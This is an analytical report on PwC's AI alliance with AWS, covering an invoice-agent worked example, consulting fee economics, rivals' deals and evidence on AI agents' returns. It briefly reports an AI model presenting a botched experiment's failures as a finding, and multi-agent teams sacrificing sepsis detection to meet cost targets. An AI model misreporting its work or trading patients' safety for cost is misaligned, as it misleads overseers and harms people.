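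Correlation between errors can help or hurt. A badly scanned invoice may cause errors at several steps, so the errors are concentrated in fewer invoices. In the extreme case, the same 2% of invoices fail at every step and the rest have no errors. Only 200 invoices are then faulty, and if they are all blurred scans, a person can easily pick them out.

Errors can also occur in groups. If a large supplier moves the price to a different column, the agent may misread every invoice from that supplier on the same day. The yearly average error rate may look acceptable even when one supplier's account is full of errors. The manufacturer should therefore track errors by supplier and by day as well as in total.

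Correlated errors do the most harm when the agent and its checks share them. If a second AI model reviews the agent's work and tends to misread the same invoices, it will miss the errors that matter most. In the table, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50% raises missed errors from 183 to 915. It also cuts review time from 137 hours to 76, so a manager who looks only at the workload might think the agent had improved.

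The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the checks wrongly stop 5% of the roughly 8,171 correct invoices, people have another 409 to review, which takes about 34 hours. Stricter checks catch more errors but usually produce more false alarms.

Redesigning the work before automating it can also reduce errors. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, a five-step process goes wrong for about 961 of 10,000 invoices, and a two-step process for 396. Gilbert's suggestion of cutting five steps to two could remove more than half of the errors if the two new steps are no harder than the old ones.

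### Releasing the agent in stages

The manufacturer can limit the damage from early mistakes by giving the agent more freedom gradually. At first the agent processes live invoices alongside the clerks, but nobody acts on its decisions. It then writes recommendations, and a clerk approves each one. Later it settles invoices under $500 alone, and the limit rises towards $2,000 if the results are good.

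Managers should decide in advance how well the agent must perform before they raise the limit. For example, they might require it to make fewer errors than the clerks for two months in a row. They also need to keep enough clerks who can do the job by hand, so that the company can return to the previous stage.

Clerks need somewhere to see the agent's work and correct it. One option is AWS Quick, a workspace that staff and agents share, which connects to a company's email, chat and databases. Thakkar (2026), who runs the product at AWS, writes in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* that AWS added documents, spreadsheets and presentations to Quick on 30 November 2026, and that agents can leave comments and make tracked edits in them. The manufacturer could keep its list of open disputes in a shared spreadsheet, where the agent updates each case and a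 clerk can see what it changed. Thakkar names Allianz and BMW Group among Quick's users.

Human reviewers tend to check less carefully as the agent gets better. A clerk who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row may hardly read the next one. The manufacturer can measure this by adding a few invoices with known errors to the queue and counting how many the clerks catch. The 90% in the calculation above should come from a test like this, and the test should be repeated.

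A company can release new versions of the agent in the same gradual way. AgentCore's Optimization service suggests changes to an agent's instructions and can split the work between the old and new versions. If the new version does better on a few hundred invoices, it can take over the rest.

### Running the agent and paying for it

If PwC runs the agent as a managed service, its staff should repeat the tests on past invoices whenever tax rules change or a new model replaces the old one.

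AgentCore's Observability service records each step the agent takes. If the manufacturer overpays for the valves, an engineer can use the record to find out whether the agent misread the price, found the wrong contract or applied the wrong rule, each of which needs a different fix. The client should make sure it can see these records itself, because otherwise it would depend on PwC to report how well PwC's own system is working.

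The manufacturer would pay PwC's fee and AWS's computing charges. AWS charges for AgentCore by use, with no minimum fee, and for every automated reasoning check, whatever the result. The bill is hard to predict because an agent may call a model a few times for a simple price difference and dozens of times for a long dispute. Page cites a McKinsey survey from May 2026 in which 93% of respondents said they had spent more on AI than planned.

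AWS introduced a spending control called Bedrock Gateway in December 2026. It is separate from the Gateway that connects agents to other programs. A company can set a dollar budget for each user or group, and the service enforces it before a request reaches a model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*. The manufacturer would have to set the budget carefully, because invoices often pile up at the end of the month and an agent that had used up its budget by the 28th could leave suppliers unpaid.

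The total cost per correctly settled invoice is a better measure of the agent than the AWS bill alone, since a weaker model may lower the bill but create more work for the clerks. The manufacturer would add up PwC's fee, AWS's charges, the cost of the clerks' review time and the cost of errors, then divide the total by the number of invoices that the agent and the clerks settled correctly. It can calculate the same figure for the clerks alone before the project starts, and write both figures into its contract with PwC.

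## Why do PwC and AWS want this deal, and what are their rivals doing?

PwC wants the Intelligent Cloud Group because it needs new ways to charge for its work as AI reduces the hours it can bill. AWS wants to sell more computing, and AI agents use a lot of it. Other consultancies have made similar deals with technology companies. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic send their own engineers into client companies, and those engineers could take some of the work that PwC hopes to do.

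### How AI changes consulting fees

Consultancies have mostly charged for time, either by the hour or at a fixed price based on the hours they expect to work. For example, a client would pay $300,000 for a project that takes 1,000 hours at $300 an hour. If each hour costs the consultancy $200 in salaries and overheads, it makes a profit of $100,000.

AI tools then cut the work to 500 hours, and using them costs $20,000. The consultancy's costs fall from $200,000 to $120,000, but its profit depends on the type of fee:

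| Type of fee | Client pays | Consultancy's costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, before AI | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | $150,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Fixed price, set before AI | $300,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| 20% of the client's savings, if it saves $1.5 million | $300,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| 20% of the client's savings, if it saves $400,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | Loss of $40,000 |
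| Hourly building work, then three years of managed service | $330,000 | $228,000 | $102,000 |

Under hourly billing, the consultancy's profit falls by 70% when it works faster. It could restore its old profit by raising its rate to $440 an hour, and the client would still save $80,000. But a client that compares consultancies by their hourly rates may refuse.

A fixed price is much better for the consultancy until its rivals buy the same tools. A rival could then offer to do the project for $220,000 and still make a $100,000 profit.

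With an outcome-based fee, the consultancy gets a share of what the client gains. In this example, it loses money unless the client saves at least $600,000. The two sides also have to agree on how much of the saving came from the project, which is hard if the client made other changes that year.

In the table's example of a managed service, the client pays $5,000 a month and running the system costs the consultancy $3,000. The total profit is close to the old figure, but the consultancy earns it over three years. If better AI cuts the running cost to $2,000 a month, the consultancy earns another $36,000 over that period. If the agents make so many mistakes that the cost rises to $5,000 a month, the consultancy earns only the $30,000 profit from the building work.

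This helps to explain why running clients' systems is one of the group's main jobs. PwC's annual review, *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow* (2026), promotes "Managed Services 2.0", which the firm says differs from traditional outsourcing by using AI from alliance partners and focusing on measurable outcomes. Managed services appeal to PwC because the firm can keep some of the gains from AI for the length of the contract, although a well-advised client will ask for a price that falls as the running costs do.

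### The fall in Accenture's shares

PwC's partners own its firms, so it has no share price. The share price of Accenture, a large consultancy listed in New York, is the easiest way to see what investors think of the industry.

On 18 June 2026 Accenture's shares fell by as much as 20%, a record for one day. They closed at $128.46, down 18% (Quartz, 2026). Dina's *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity* (2026) linked the fall to a fear that AI will take over much of the work consultants do. StockStory's *Why Accenture (ACN) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) described a worry that Accenture may permanently have fewer hours to bill if AI automates analytical work.

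Accenture had other problems that day, however. Rooprai reports in *Accenture forecast takes hit from Iran war, shares tumble over 17%* that the war had cost the company's Middle East business $400 million in the quarter. Accenture also blamed weak demand from the US federal government when it lowered the top of its forecast for annual growth from 5% to 4%. Its quarterly revenue still rose about 6%, but new bookings, the contracts that bring in future revenue, fell about 2% to $19.3 billion.

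Investors treated the results as bad news for the whole industry. Shares in Infosys, Cognizant and IBM fell between 5.7% and 10.5%, and Capgemini's fell 8.9%. Phil Fersht, chief analyst at HFS Research, told Rooprai that clients were concentrating their spending on targeted AI investments while broader consulting remained under pressure. If Fersht is right, a consultancy needs to sell AI projects to grow, and PwC has good reason to create a group to do that.

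The shares later recovered, closing at $212.30 on 1 October after the next set of results (Insider Monkey, *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*). That was about a third above their price just before the June fall, but still well below where they started the year. On the results call, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, called AI a "tailwind" and said that more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the company during the financial year (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). The June fall is therefore good evidence that investors were afraid, but only weakly suggests that AI was already destroying consultancies' revenue.

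*Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) notes that Accenture's bookings were particularly weak in managed services. That should worry PwC more than the share price, because PwC hopes this type of work will replace lost hours. One weak quarter during a war doesn't prove that demand is shrinking, but moving into managed services doesn't guarantee growth.

### PwC's own results

PwC's revenue for the year to June 2026 was $60.2 billion, up 3.5% in local currencies. Advisory, the business that sells consulting, brought in the most:

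- **Advisory:** $25.8 billion, up 4.2%, or 3.0% after PwC adjusts for businesses that it sold or moved between divisions.
- **Assurance, which includes audit:** $20.5 billion, up 0.7%, or 2.6% adjusted.
- **Tax and legal services:** $13.8 billion, up 6.5%, or 6.3% adjusted.

On the adjusted figures, advisory grew less than half as fast as tax and legal work. PwC says advisory started the year well but slowed towards the end, and it blames geopolitical and economic uncertainty. Revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose by only 0.7%, which The Irish Times' *PwC revenue growth trails Deloitte and EY* (2026) attributed to the Iran war and a slowdown in work for the Saudi government. PwC is growing more slowly than two of its closest rivals and needs its largest business to do better, though these figures don't show that AI has cut its fees.

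Alliances with technology companies are one of PwC's main ways of getting advisory work. In 2025 it called them the "core engine of our business", according to Iacone's *PwC Reports Second Year of Slower Revenue Growth, Lags Peers*. In 2026 it reported that wins through alliances "grew strongly", but gave no figure.

Accenture gives more precise figures. Its ten largest technology partners were involved in more than 60% of its revenue in the 2026 financial year, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*. Revenue from that work grew by 6%, faster than the company as a whole. Revenue from work with eight newer AI and data partners more than doubled, and bookings more than tripled. The partners may not have brought in all of these clients, since a company that already uses AWS or Microsoft software may hire Accenture for other reasons. But a consultancy without such partners would struggle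 to compete for much of this work.

AI has already brought consultancies some new business. The Irish Times' *EY revenue rises as AI consulting offsets slowdown in deal work* (2025) reported that EY's consulting revenue recovered in the year to June 2025 because of demand for AI. AI can reduce the hours in each project while increasing the number of projects. In the example above, a consultancy that bills by the hour would need more than three AI-assisted projects to earn the profit it used to make on one.

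### What AWS gains

AWS earns money when customers use its computers, and agents can use far more computing than people do. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in an interview before re:Invent that "Agents are frankly the super users of the cloud today" (Furrier, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*). Furrier explains that a human analyst sends a query, reads the result and decides what to ask next, while an agent can split the same problem into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them all at once, and then start more to fill the gaps.

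Suppose each query costs one cent, a price invented for illustration. The analyst's 30 queries a day would cost 30 cents. An agent that runs 2,000 queries would cost $20, before any charge for the AI model. This is why AWS might care more about how many agents its customers run than about the price of each one.

AWS also gains before an agent does any work, because the group will often move a client's software and data to AWS when it modernises them. A company with its customer records and payment software on AWS has a reason to run its agents there too, since moving the data elsewhere takes time and money.

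PwC can offer AWS access to the people who approve AI agent projects. AWS knows companies' technology managers well, but an agent that handles payments or drug safety complaints also needs support from the finance director, the head of compliance and the managers whose staff will work with it. PwC already advises many of these people.

The two firms' interests differ if PwC accepts an outcome-based fee, because PwC may then have to share the loss if the agents don't save the client money, while AWS gets paid for computing either way. PwC would also want to limit the computing bill if it ran the system for a fixed monthly price. A client can benefit from this by having PwC's fee cover the AWS charges.

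### How AWS rewards its partners

AWS helps consultancies in return for the business they bring it. In joint selling, AWS's salespeople and a firm's consultants pursue the same client and share information about it. AWS also provides market development funds, which help pay for a firm's advertising, events and other promotion.

At re:Invent in 2026, AWS made more partners eligible for this money and put its tools for joint selling and marketing on a single website, Partner Central. Partners can use it to plan a campaign, request funds and see how many potential clients responded. Haranas gives the example of Caylent, a smaller AWS partner, which uploaded lists of prospective clients. In under five minutes, it received scores for 72% of them showing how well each matched its services, and learned that 26% qualified for AWS programmes. Caylent's marketing chief said such a detailed list used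 to take two weeks.

Partners can also use the website to create case studies and white papers. AWS helps partners produce these success stories as marketing, but that doesn't mean the figures in them are false, or that AWS paid for any of PwC's stories.

AWS's partner launches that week also included programmes for forward-deployed engineers, whom a technology supplier or consultancy places inside a client company to build systems there. The data company Palantir made the role popular. The main difference from traditional consultants is that these engineers write and test working software alongside the people who will use it, instead of recommending what someone else should build.

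A firm of PwC's size can negotiate its own terms with AWS, which put an undisclosed amount into their previous agreement. An AWS contribution could lower the price of a client's first project or pay for a trial. The client should ask whether its quote includes AWS money and what happens to the price when that money runs out.

### AWS's own engineers

AWS competes with its partners for some of this work. In June 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in its Forward Deployed Engineering department, according to SiliconANGLE's *Real-world AI solving complicated problems* (2026). Francessca Vasquez, the AWS vice-president in charge, said many companies wanted help putting AI to use quickly. The department places engineers with clients and aims to deploy systems in 45 days. SiliconANGLE describes this as a shift from traditional consulting to building AI systems with the client, who should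 eventually be able to manage without AWS's help.

AWS has committed $1 billion, enough to pay for 1,000 engineers for two and a half years if each costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. This is an estimate, because the investment may also cover software and training.

AWS's own engineers can do some of the same work as the group. A bank that wants one agent for payment disputes could ask them to build it in 45 days instead of hiring PwC. PwC has a better chance when the bank also needs to change how several departments work, or wants someone to run the agent for years. The two firms are less likely to compete in the American public sector, where AWS's engineers work with government bodies but the Intelligent Cloud Group will not operate.

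Another advantage for AWS is that it can afford to sell engineering cheaply. If a new client will bring AWS $300,000 a year in profit from computing, AWS could provide $300,000 of free engineering and recover the cost within a year. PwC earns its profit from the services themselves, so it would need the client or AWS to pay for the same work.

### What the rivals have agreed

Most large consultancies now have a deal of this kind, but they have committed to quite different things. Dina mentions two deals from 2026. KPMG gave all its staff access to Anthropic's Claude in June, and Accenture and Google Cloud set up a unit in September to put engineers inside client companies. Deloitte's closest equivalent is an agreement with Anthropic from October 2025, and EY's is a set of agents it built with the chip company Nvidia. The table also includes WPP's agreement with AWS, which Telecompaper reported.

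| Deal | Staff involved | Other suppliers the firm works with | Who does the work or runs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC and AWS (November 2026) | No figure | Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | PwC can run systems for clients |
| Accenture and Google Cloud (September 2026) | 1,000 engineers | At least nine other large technology partners | Engineers work inside client companies |
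| KPMG and Anthropic (June 2026) | Claude for 276,000 staff | Microsoft | KPMG's staff use Claude |
| Deloitte and Anthropic (October 2025) | Claude for more than 470,000 staff; training for 15,000 | AWS, Google Cloud | Deloitte's staff use Claude |
| EY and Nvidia (March 2025) | 150 agents to support 80,000 tax staff | Microsoft | EY uses the agents in its tax work |
| WPP and AWS (2026) | No figure | Google | WPP helps customers deploy AWS's AI |

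The largest numbers in the table don't represent the largest commitments to clients. When KPMG gives Claude to 276,000 people, it is mainly buying software for its own staff. Some will use it on client projects, but others may hardly open it. Accenture's 1,000 engineers are a better measure of how much a unit can build. If a typical project took ten of them six months, the unit could complete about 200 a year.

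PwC's deal with AWS combines both approaches, since PwC will use AWS's agents itself and build them for clients. PwC also offers to run the systems afterwards, which may help it compete with Accenture's unit, although Accenture also has a large managed services business.

WPP's agreement is narrower, covering online selling and customer experience. The WPP unit is an "Advanced" AWS partner, the middle of three levels. WPP is unlikely to compete seriously with PwC for work on banks' payment systems or drug makers' quality controls, but either firm could help a bank with customer service.

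Several of these firms have published figures for agreements with other suppliers. WPP agreed in 2025 to spend $400 million on Google's technology over five years, and KPMG announced a $2 billion, five-year commitment to Microsoft's cloud and AI services in 2023. PwC's US firm announced an investment in its Google Cloud alliance that works out to about $133 million a year.

None of the consultancies relies on a single supplier, because their clients use different cloud providers and AI models. A consultancy that worked only with AWS would lose clients that had chosen Microsoft or Google. A signed agreement therefore does not guarantee that AWS will get PwC's future projects, so AWS has to keep giving PwC reasons to recommend its services.

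### PwC's other AI alliances

Besides AWS, PwC made or expanded alliances with at least four AI or cloud companies in 2026. The alliances cover different work, though some overlap.

PwC expanded its alliance with **Anthropic** in May. It will use Claude to write software for clients, help with takeovers, and redesign functions such as finance, supply chains and human resources, according to CIO. The takeover work includes examining a company before a client buys it and combining the two businesses afterwards. PwC is also creating a finance business group around Claude and tried the tools on its own work first, International Accounting Bulletin reported. PwC plans to give its American teams Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, and later to extend both to hundreds of thousands of staff worldwide. The two companies will train and certify 30,000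 PwC professionals, according to AI Spectrum India.

PwC and OpenAI are offering agents that do the work of corporate finance departments, from forecasting and procurement to payments and tax, while PwC's staff supervise. OpenAI uses such agents in its own finance department and says it has handled five times as many contracts without adding staff (Crosdale, 2026, *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents*). OpenAI has unusually skilled users and relatively new systems, so an old manufacturer should not expect the same result.

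In October, PwC announced an alliance with the Canadian AI company **Cohere**, beginning in Canada. It uses North, Cohere's software for agents and for searching company documents. Clients can run North in a private cloud, on their own premises or on machines with no connection to outside networks ("air-gapped" machines), according to WebWire's *Cohere and PwC partner to accelerate secure enterprise AI adoption*. This would suit a defence supplier or a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside data centre.

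Roy reported that the American firm's January agreement with Google Cloud aims to modernise clients' security operations and use AI tools to strengthen their defences against cyber attacks.

PwC could therefore propose agents that use Claude, agents from OpenAI, or agents that run on AWS to a finance director. Agents on AWS can also use Claude or OpenAI's models, because Amazon Bedrock offers both. AWS provides the service and bills for it if PwC builds a Claude agent on Bedrock, but it may get much less of the business if the client buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

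The choice affects where the client's data goes, who controls the agent's permissions and how hard it would be to change models later. PwC's partnerships give it experience with each option, but also commercial ties to nearly every supplier it might recommend, so a client should ask why PwC prefers one of them for its project.

### AI companies that do the work themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic work with consultancies but also have their own deployment businesses. In 2026, OpenAI set up a company to place engineers with clients. Anthropic and investors including Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs founded one to serve mid-sized companies.

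Investors such as Blackstone own or part-own many businesses, which they can introduce to the engineers as potential clients. A consultancy usually has to win these clients one by one. Mid-sized companies may also find an AI company's small engineering team cheaper than a large consultancy.

An AI company's engineers may also learn about a new model's abilities and weaknesses before outsiders do. When a client's agent keeps failing at a task, they can take the problem directly to the people who build the model, whereas PwC would have to ask its partner for help.

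### Will clients still need consultancies?

The case for consultancies is that little of the work involves the AI model. With the invoice agent, for example, much of the effort would go into records, old software and getting people to agree on who decides what. OpenAI's engineers may know the model thoroughly but not know how a German manufacturer approves a payment. A large company may also use software from AWS, Microsoft and SAP, and would rather have one firm make it all work together than settle disputes between its suppliers.

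PwC also has staff and contracts in many countries, and a bank's board may prefer to give responsibility for sensitive work to a firm that understands its regulators and will still be there in five years. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic all have engineers who work directly with clients, yet they still want PwC as a partner, so they evidently don't expect their own teams to reach every client soon.

But those partnerships may be temporary. A technology company could use PwC to reach clients now, learn what they need and later sell them a finished product. AI is also getting better at tasks that fill many consulting hours, such as reading old code, writing code to connect programs and preparing test cases. If a project falls from 1,000 hours to 100, two of the client's own engineers may be able to do it with a few weeks of help from a supplier.

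The client's own staff also know things that no outside firm does, such as which customer records are unreliable and which official procedures everyone ignores. If they build the agent themselves, the company keeps that knowledge and the skills they gain. A client that has PwC build and run the agent may find after three years that none of its own staff can repair it, which would weaken the client's position in negotiating the next contract.

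Consultancies will probably keep the large projects that cross several departments and countries, especially in regulated industries with old computer systems, which are the kind the Intelligent Cloud Group has chosen for its launch. Consultancies are more likely to lose smaller projects with a clear task and modern software, where an AWS team can build an agent in 45 days or the client can do it alone. Many companies fall between these two groups because they need help to start but not to continue. They could hire PwC for the redesign and have their own engineers work on the system from the beginning, with a contract that lets them take over running it after the first year.

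## Do AI agents pay off in companies?

Executives often report that AI agents have made their staff more productive, but far fewer report that AI has raised revenue or cut costs. In outside tests, the best agents can do much of an office task, but a person usually has to check and finish the work.

PwC says companies get weak returns from AI mainly because they add it without reorganising their work, and the Intelligent Cloud Group sells that reorganisation. PwC is partly right, but the agents' limits also reduce returns, especially on long jobs that need judgement.

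Most figures on returns from AI agents come from questionnaires, many written by firms that sell AI services. An experiment would give the best evidence. A bank with 200 branches could give agents to 100 chosen at random, then compare costs and errors in the two groups a year later.

### Surveys by firms that sell AI services

In April 2025 PwC surveyed 308 executives in the United States about AI agents. About 88% planned to increase their AI budgets over the next year because of agents, and about 79% said their companies were already adopting them. Of those adopters, 66% reported higher productivity, which is roughly half of everyone surveyed, and 57% reported cost savings.

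More than half of the respondents were directors, who rank below vice-presidents and probably know more about their own team's speed than about the company's profits. Use was also limited, as about 68% said that half or fewer of their employees interacted with agents in their everyday work.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, although some of the respondents' forecasts can soon be checked. About 71% agreed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and learn as flexibly as a person, would exist within two years, or by spring 2027. Half expected their company's operating model to be unrecognisable by then. PwC Ireland's *PwC’s AI Agent Survey* (2025), a later Irish edition, reported that 70% planned bigger AI budgets and described adoption at scale as slow.

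PwC's rivals publish similar numbers. Two-thirds of organisations in a Deloitte survey reported measurable gains in productivity and efficiency, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Investments Continue to Remain Key Priority for Tech Industry* (2026). In EY's American survey, 96% of organisations investing in AI reported productivity improvements. Both figures count a 1% gain the same as a 50% gain, so they don't show whether the gains covered the cost of the AI.

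Accenture surveyed 3,000 senior leaders and 3,000 other employees in July 2026. More than two-thirds of the leaders said agents had improved productivity more than they expected. But only 23% of companies reported lasting value that they could show to their board, down from 32% earlier in the year, according to CIO Dive.

Both answers can be true. Suppose an agent saves 50 clerks half an hour each a day. The clerks will notice the saving, which totals 25 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs. But unless the company handles more work with the same staff, cuts overtime or moves people to other jobs, the saving won't show up in its accounts, and the finance director may see only the cost of the agent.

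Executives also tend to overrate their own companies. In PwC's 2026 survey on operations, 85% said they were ahead of most competitors in digital transformation, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *PwC Data Reveals Growing Gap Between AI Ambition and Execution*. Only about half of the companies in any market can be ahead of most of the others, so many of these executives were wrong unless PwC surveyed mainly the leaders. In the same survey, 89% said their technology investments had not fully delivered the expected results.

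### What chief executives told PwC

PwC's largest survey covers AI in general, including agents. PwC questioned 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reported that 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI. Another 33% reported either higher revenue or lower costs, and 12% reported both. AI had raised costs at 22% of the companies, according to TechSpot.

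This is more believable than a survey in which nearly everyone succeeds, because PwC would presumably like to tell clients that AI pays off. But bad news can also help a consultancy sell its services, since a chief executive who reads that most companies are failing has a reason to ask for help.

PwC (2026) surveyed 351 of the same chief executives again between 15 May and 22 June 2026. Of these, 18% reported lower costs, 4% higher revenue and 9% both, so 31% reported some gain. PwC called this similar to late 2025, when "about one-third" had reported a gain.

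That comparison is doubtful. The January figures of 33%, 12% and 56% add up to 101% because of rounding, so about 45% of companies probably had some gain in late 2025. TechSpot's figures give a similar share, with about a third of companies reporting higher revenue, 26% lower costs and 12% both. Either the share of companies with gains fell sharply, or PwC changed how it counts them, perhaps by excluding companies whose revenue and costs both rose. The share does not appear to have grown in either case, although AI models improved a lot in those eight months. The smaller sample also has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

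Of the chief executives, 51% reported a change in AI's effect on their business since the first survey, for example from a gain to no effect. PwC concluded that value was moving between companies. Many chief executives may also have been guessing, since few companies can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes their costs and revenue in a year.

### A survey by economists

University and central-bank economists found even smaller effects in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, four of the group's five launch countries. Around 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had made no difference to their productivity or employment over the previous three years.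 The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The economists chose companies to represent each economy, whereas EY's 96% covers only organisations that were investing in AI, which probably explains much of the difference. The question also covered the previous three years, so the answers would mostly not reflect the agents that companies began to use in 2026.

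### The claim about PwC's own code

CrewAI, which makes software for running teams of agents, uses PwC as a success story in its marketing. It claims that PwC's accuracy in generating code rose from about 10% to more than 70% after PwC adopted its agents. Blake (2026), in *CrewAI Agents Power PwC 70% Code Accuracy Gain*, traces the figures to a report on CrewAI's own survey from February 2026. The headline understates the claimed change, since a rise from 10% to 70% is sevenfold.

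Blake does not define "accuracy." It could be the share of programs that run without crashing, that pass a set of tests, or that PwC's consultants accept without changes. These measures would be worth very different amounts to a client, because a program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong tax.

The starting point is also suspiciously low. A model that gets only 10% of its code right is either old or doing something unusual, such as writing in a rare programming language. If PwC switched to a better model at the same time, some of the improvement would have happened without CrewAI.

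Even at 70% accuracy, three in ten pieces of code are wrong, and a programmer has to find them. The claim would be useful if PwC published the tasks, the model and how long its programmers spent on corrections before and after the change.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tested agents on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

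*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for their tasks on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had handed it in. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that needed judgement.

One mistake shows why checking an agent's work can take so long. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who did not check the experiment's setup might have found the report convincing.

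A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that an agent saves 65% of the labour. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If the employee needs three hours to check the agent's draft and three to fix it, the agent saves four hours. If the draft has a hidden flaw in its method and the employee has to start again, the company loses the three hours spent checking.

The gain can come suddenly once a model is good enough. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Eight months earlier, an Epoch researcher had tried to give his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

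Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a client can't rely on a high public ranking as proof that a model will do the client's work unaided.

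Epoch used only a few tasks, and research is harder to reduce to rules than handling the mismatched invoices described earlier, so agents may do better in an accounts department. But much of the work that a bank or drug company would like to automate also involves unclear questions and scattered information.

### Other tests of office work

Other organisations have tested agents on longer jobs:

- **AA-Briefcase** consists of projects that would take a person several weeks. The agent has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.
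- **ORGWorld** simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it has to follow the organisation's rules. The results come from EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).
- **OSWorld 2.0** tests whether an agent can use a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own results for its model.
- **The Remote Labor Index** uses real freelance projects, such as product design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work, as Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, explained when it launched.

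| Test | Best result reported | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of tasks | No model met even half of the criteria on 31 of 91 tasks |
| ORGWorld (December 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of workdays | Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%; 13 of 18 models completed under 20% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task | The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at about 75 minutes |
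| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | The agent Manus completed 2.5% of projects acceptably | Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 0.8% |

The percentages are not comparable with one another. AA-Briefcase requires an agent to meet every criterion, so a long report with one missing detail counts as a failure, even though a client might accept it after a quick correction.

ORGWorld is closer to how a company would use an agent day to day. If Fable 5.2 has a 69.6% chance of completing each day, and failures on different days are independent, it would complete all five days of a work week only about 16% of the time. The choice of model is just as important, because a company that chose one of the 13 weakest to save money would have an agent that fails on more than four days out of five.

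The Remote Labor Index figures are more than a year old, so they are of little use for judging current models. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* later reported that scores on this index were rising more slowly than scores on tests of separate skills. One likely reason is that a freelance project fails if any important part of it fails.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, selects tasks from industries according to their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this is a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues also note that many jobs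 already don't justify the price of a model as expensive as Fable 5.2.

In February 2026, Epoch AI objected to such tests for a different reason. It expected AI systems that improved on them to also become more useful economically, but found the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole job. An employee usually has to find out what the task is, who has the information and whether last month's instructions still apply.

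### When several agents work together

PwC recommends that companies connect many agents across departments, and on its survey page it names its own agent OS as the kind of software they need. A team of agents can divide up a large job, but it can also miss problems that a single agent would catch.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same AI model. In one task, the agents used 400 made-up patient records to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then tested the program on 100 other made-up records, 28 of which described patients with sepsis.

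Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445.

A single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each part to a different programmer agent. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times.

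A company can't assume that a stronger model will make a safer team of agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but five or less for two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

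A client that measured only costs would probably have preferred the team. Missing a patient with sepsis saves $3,500 on paper, so missing 17 would cut the average cost by almost $600 per patient. A company judging whether agents pay off needs to count the harm they do as well as the money they save.

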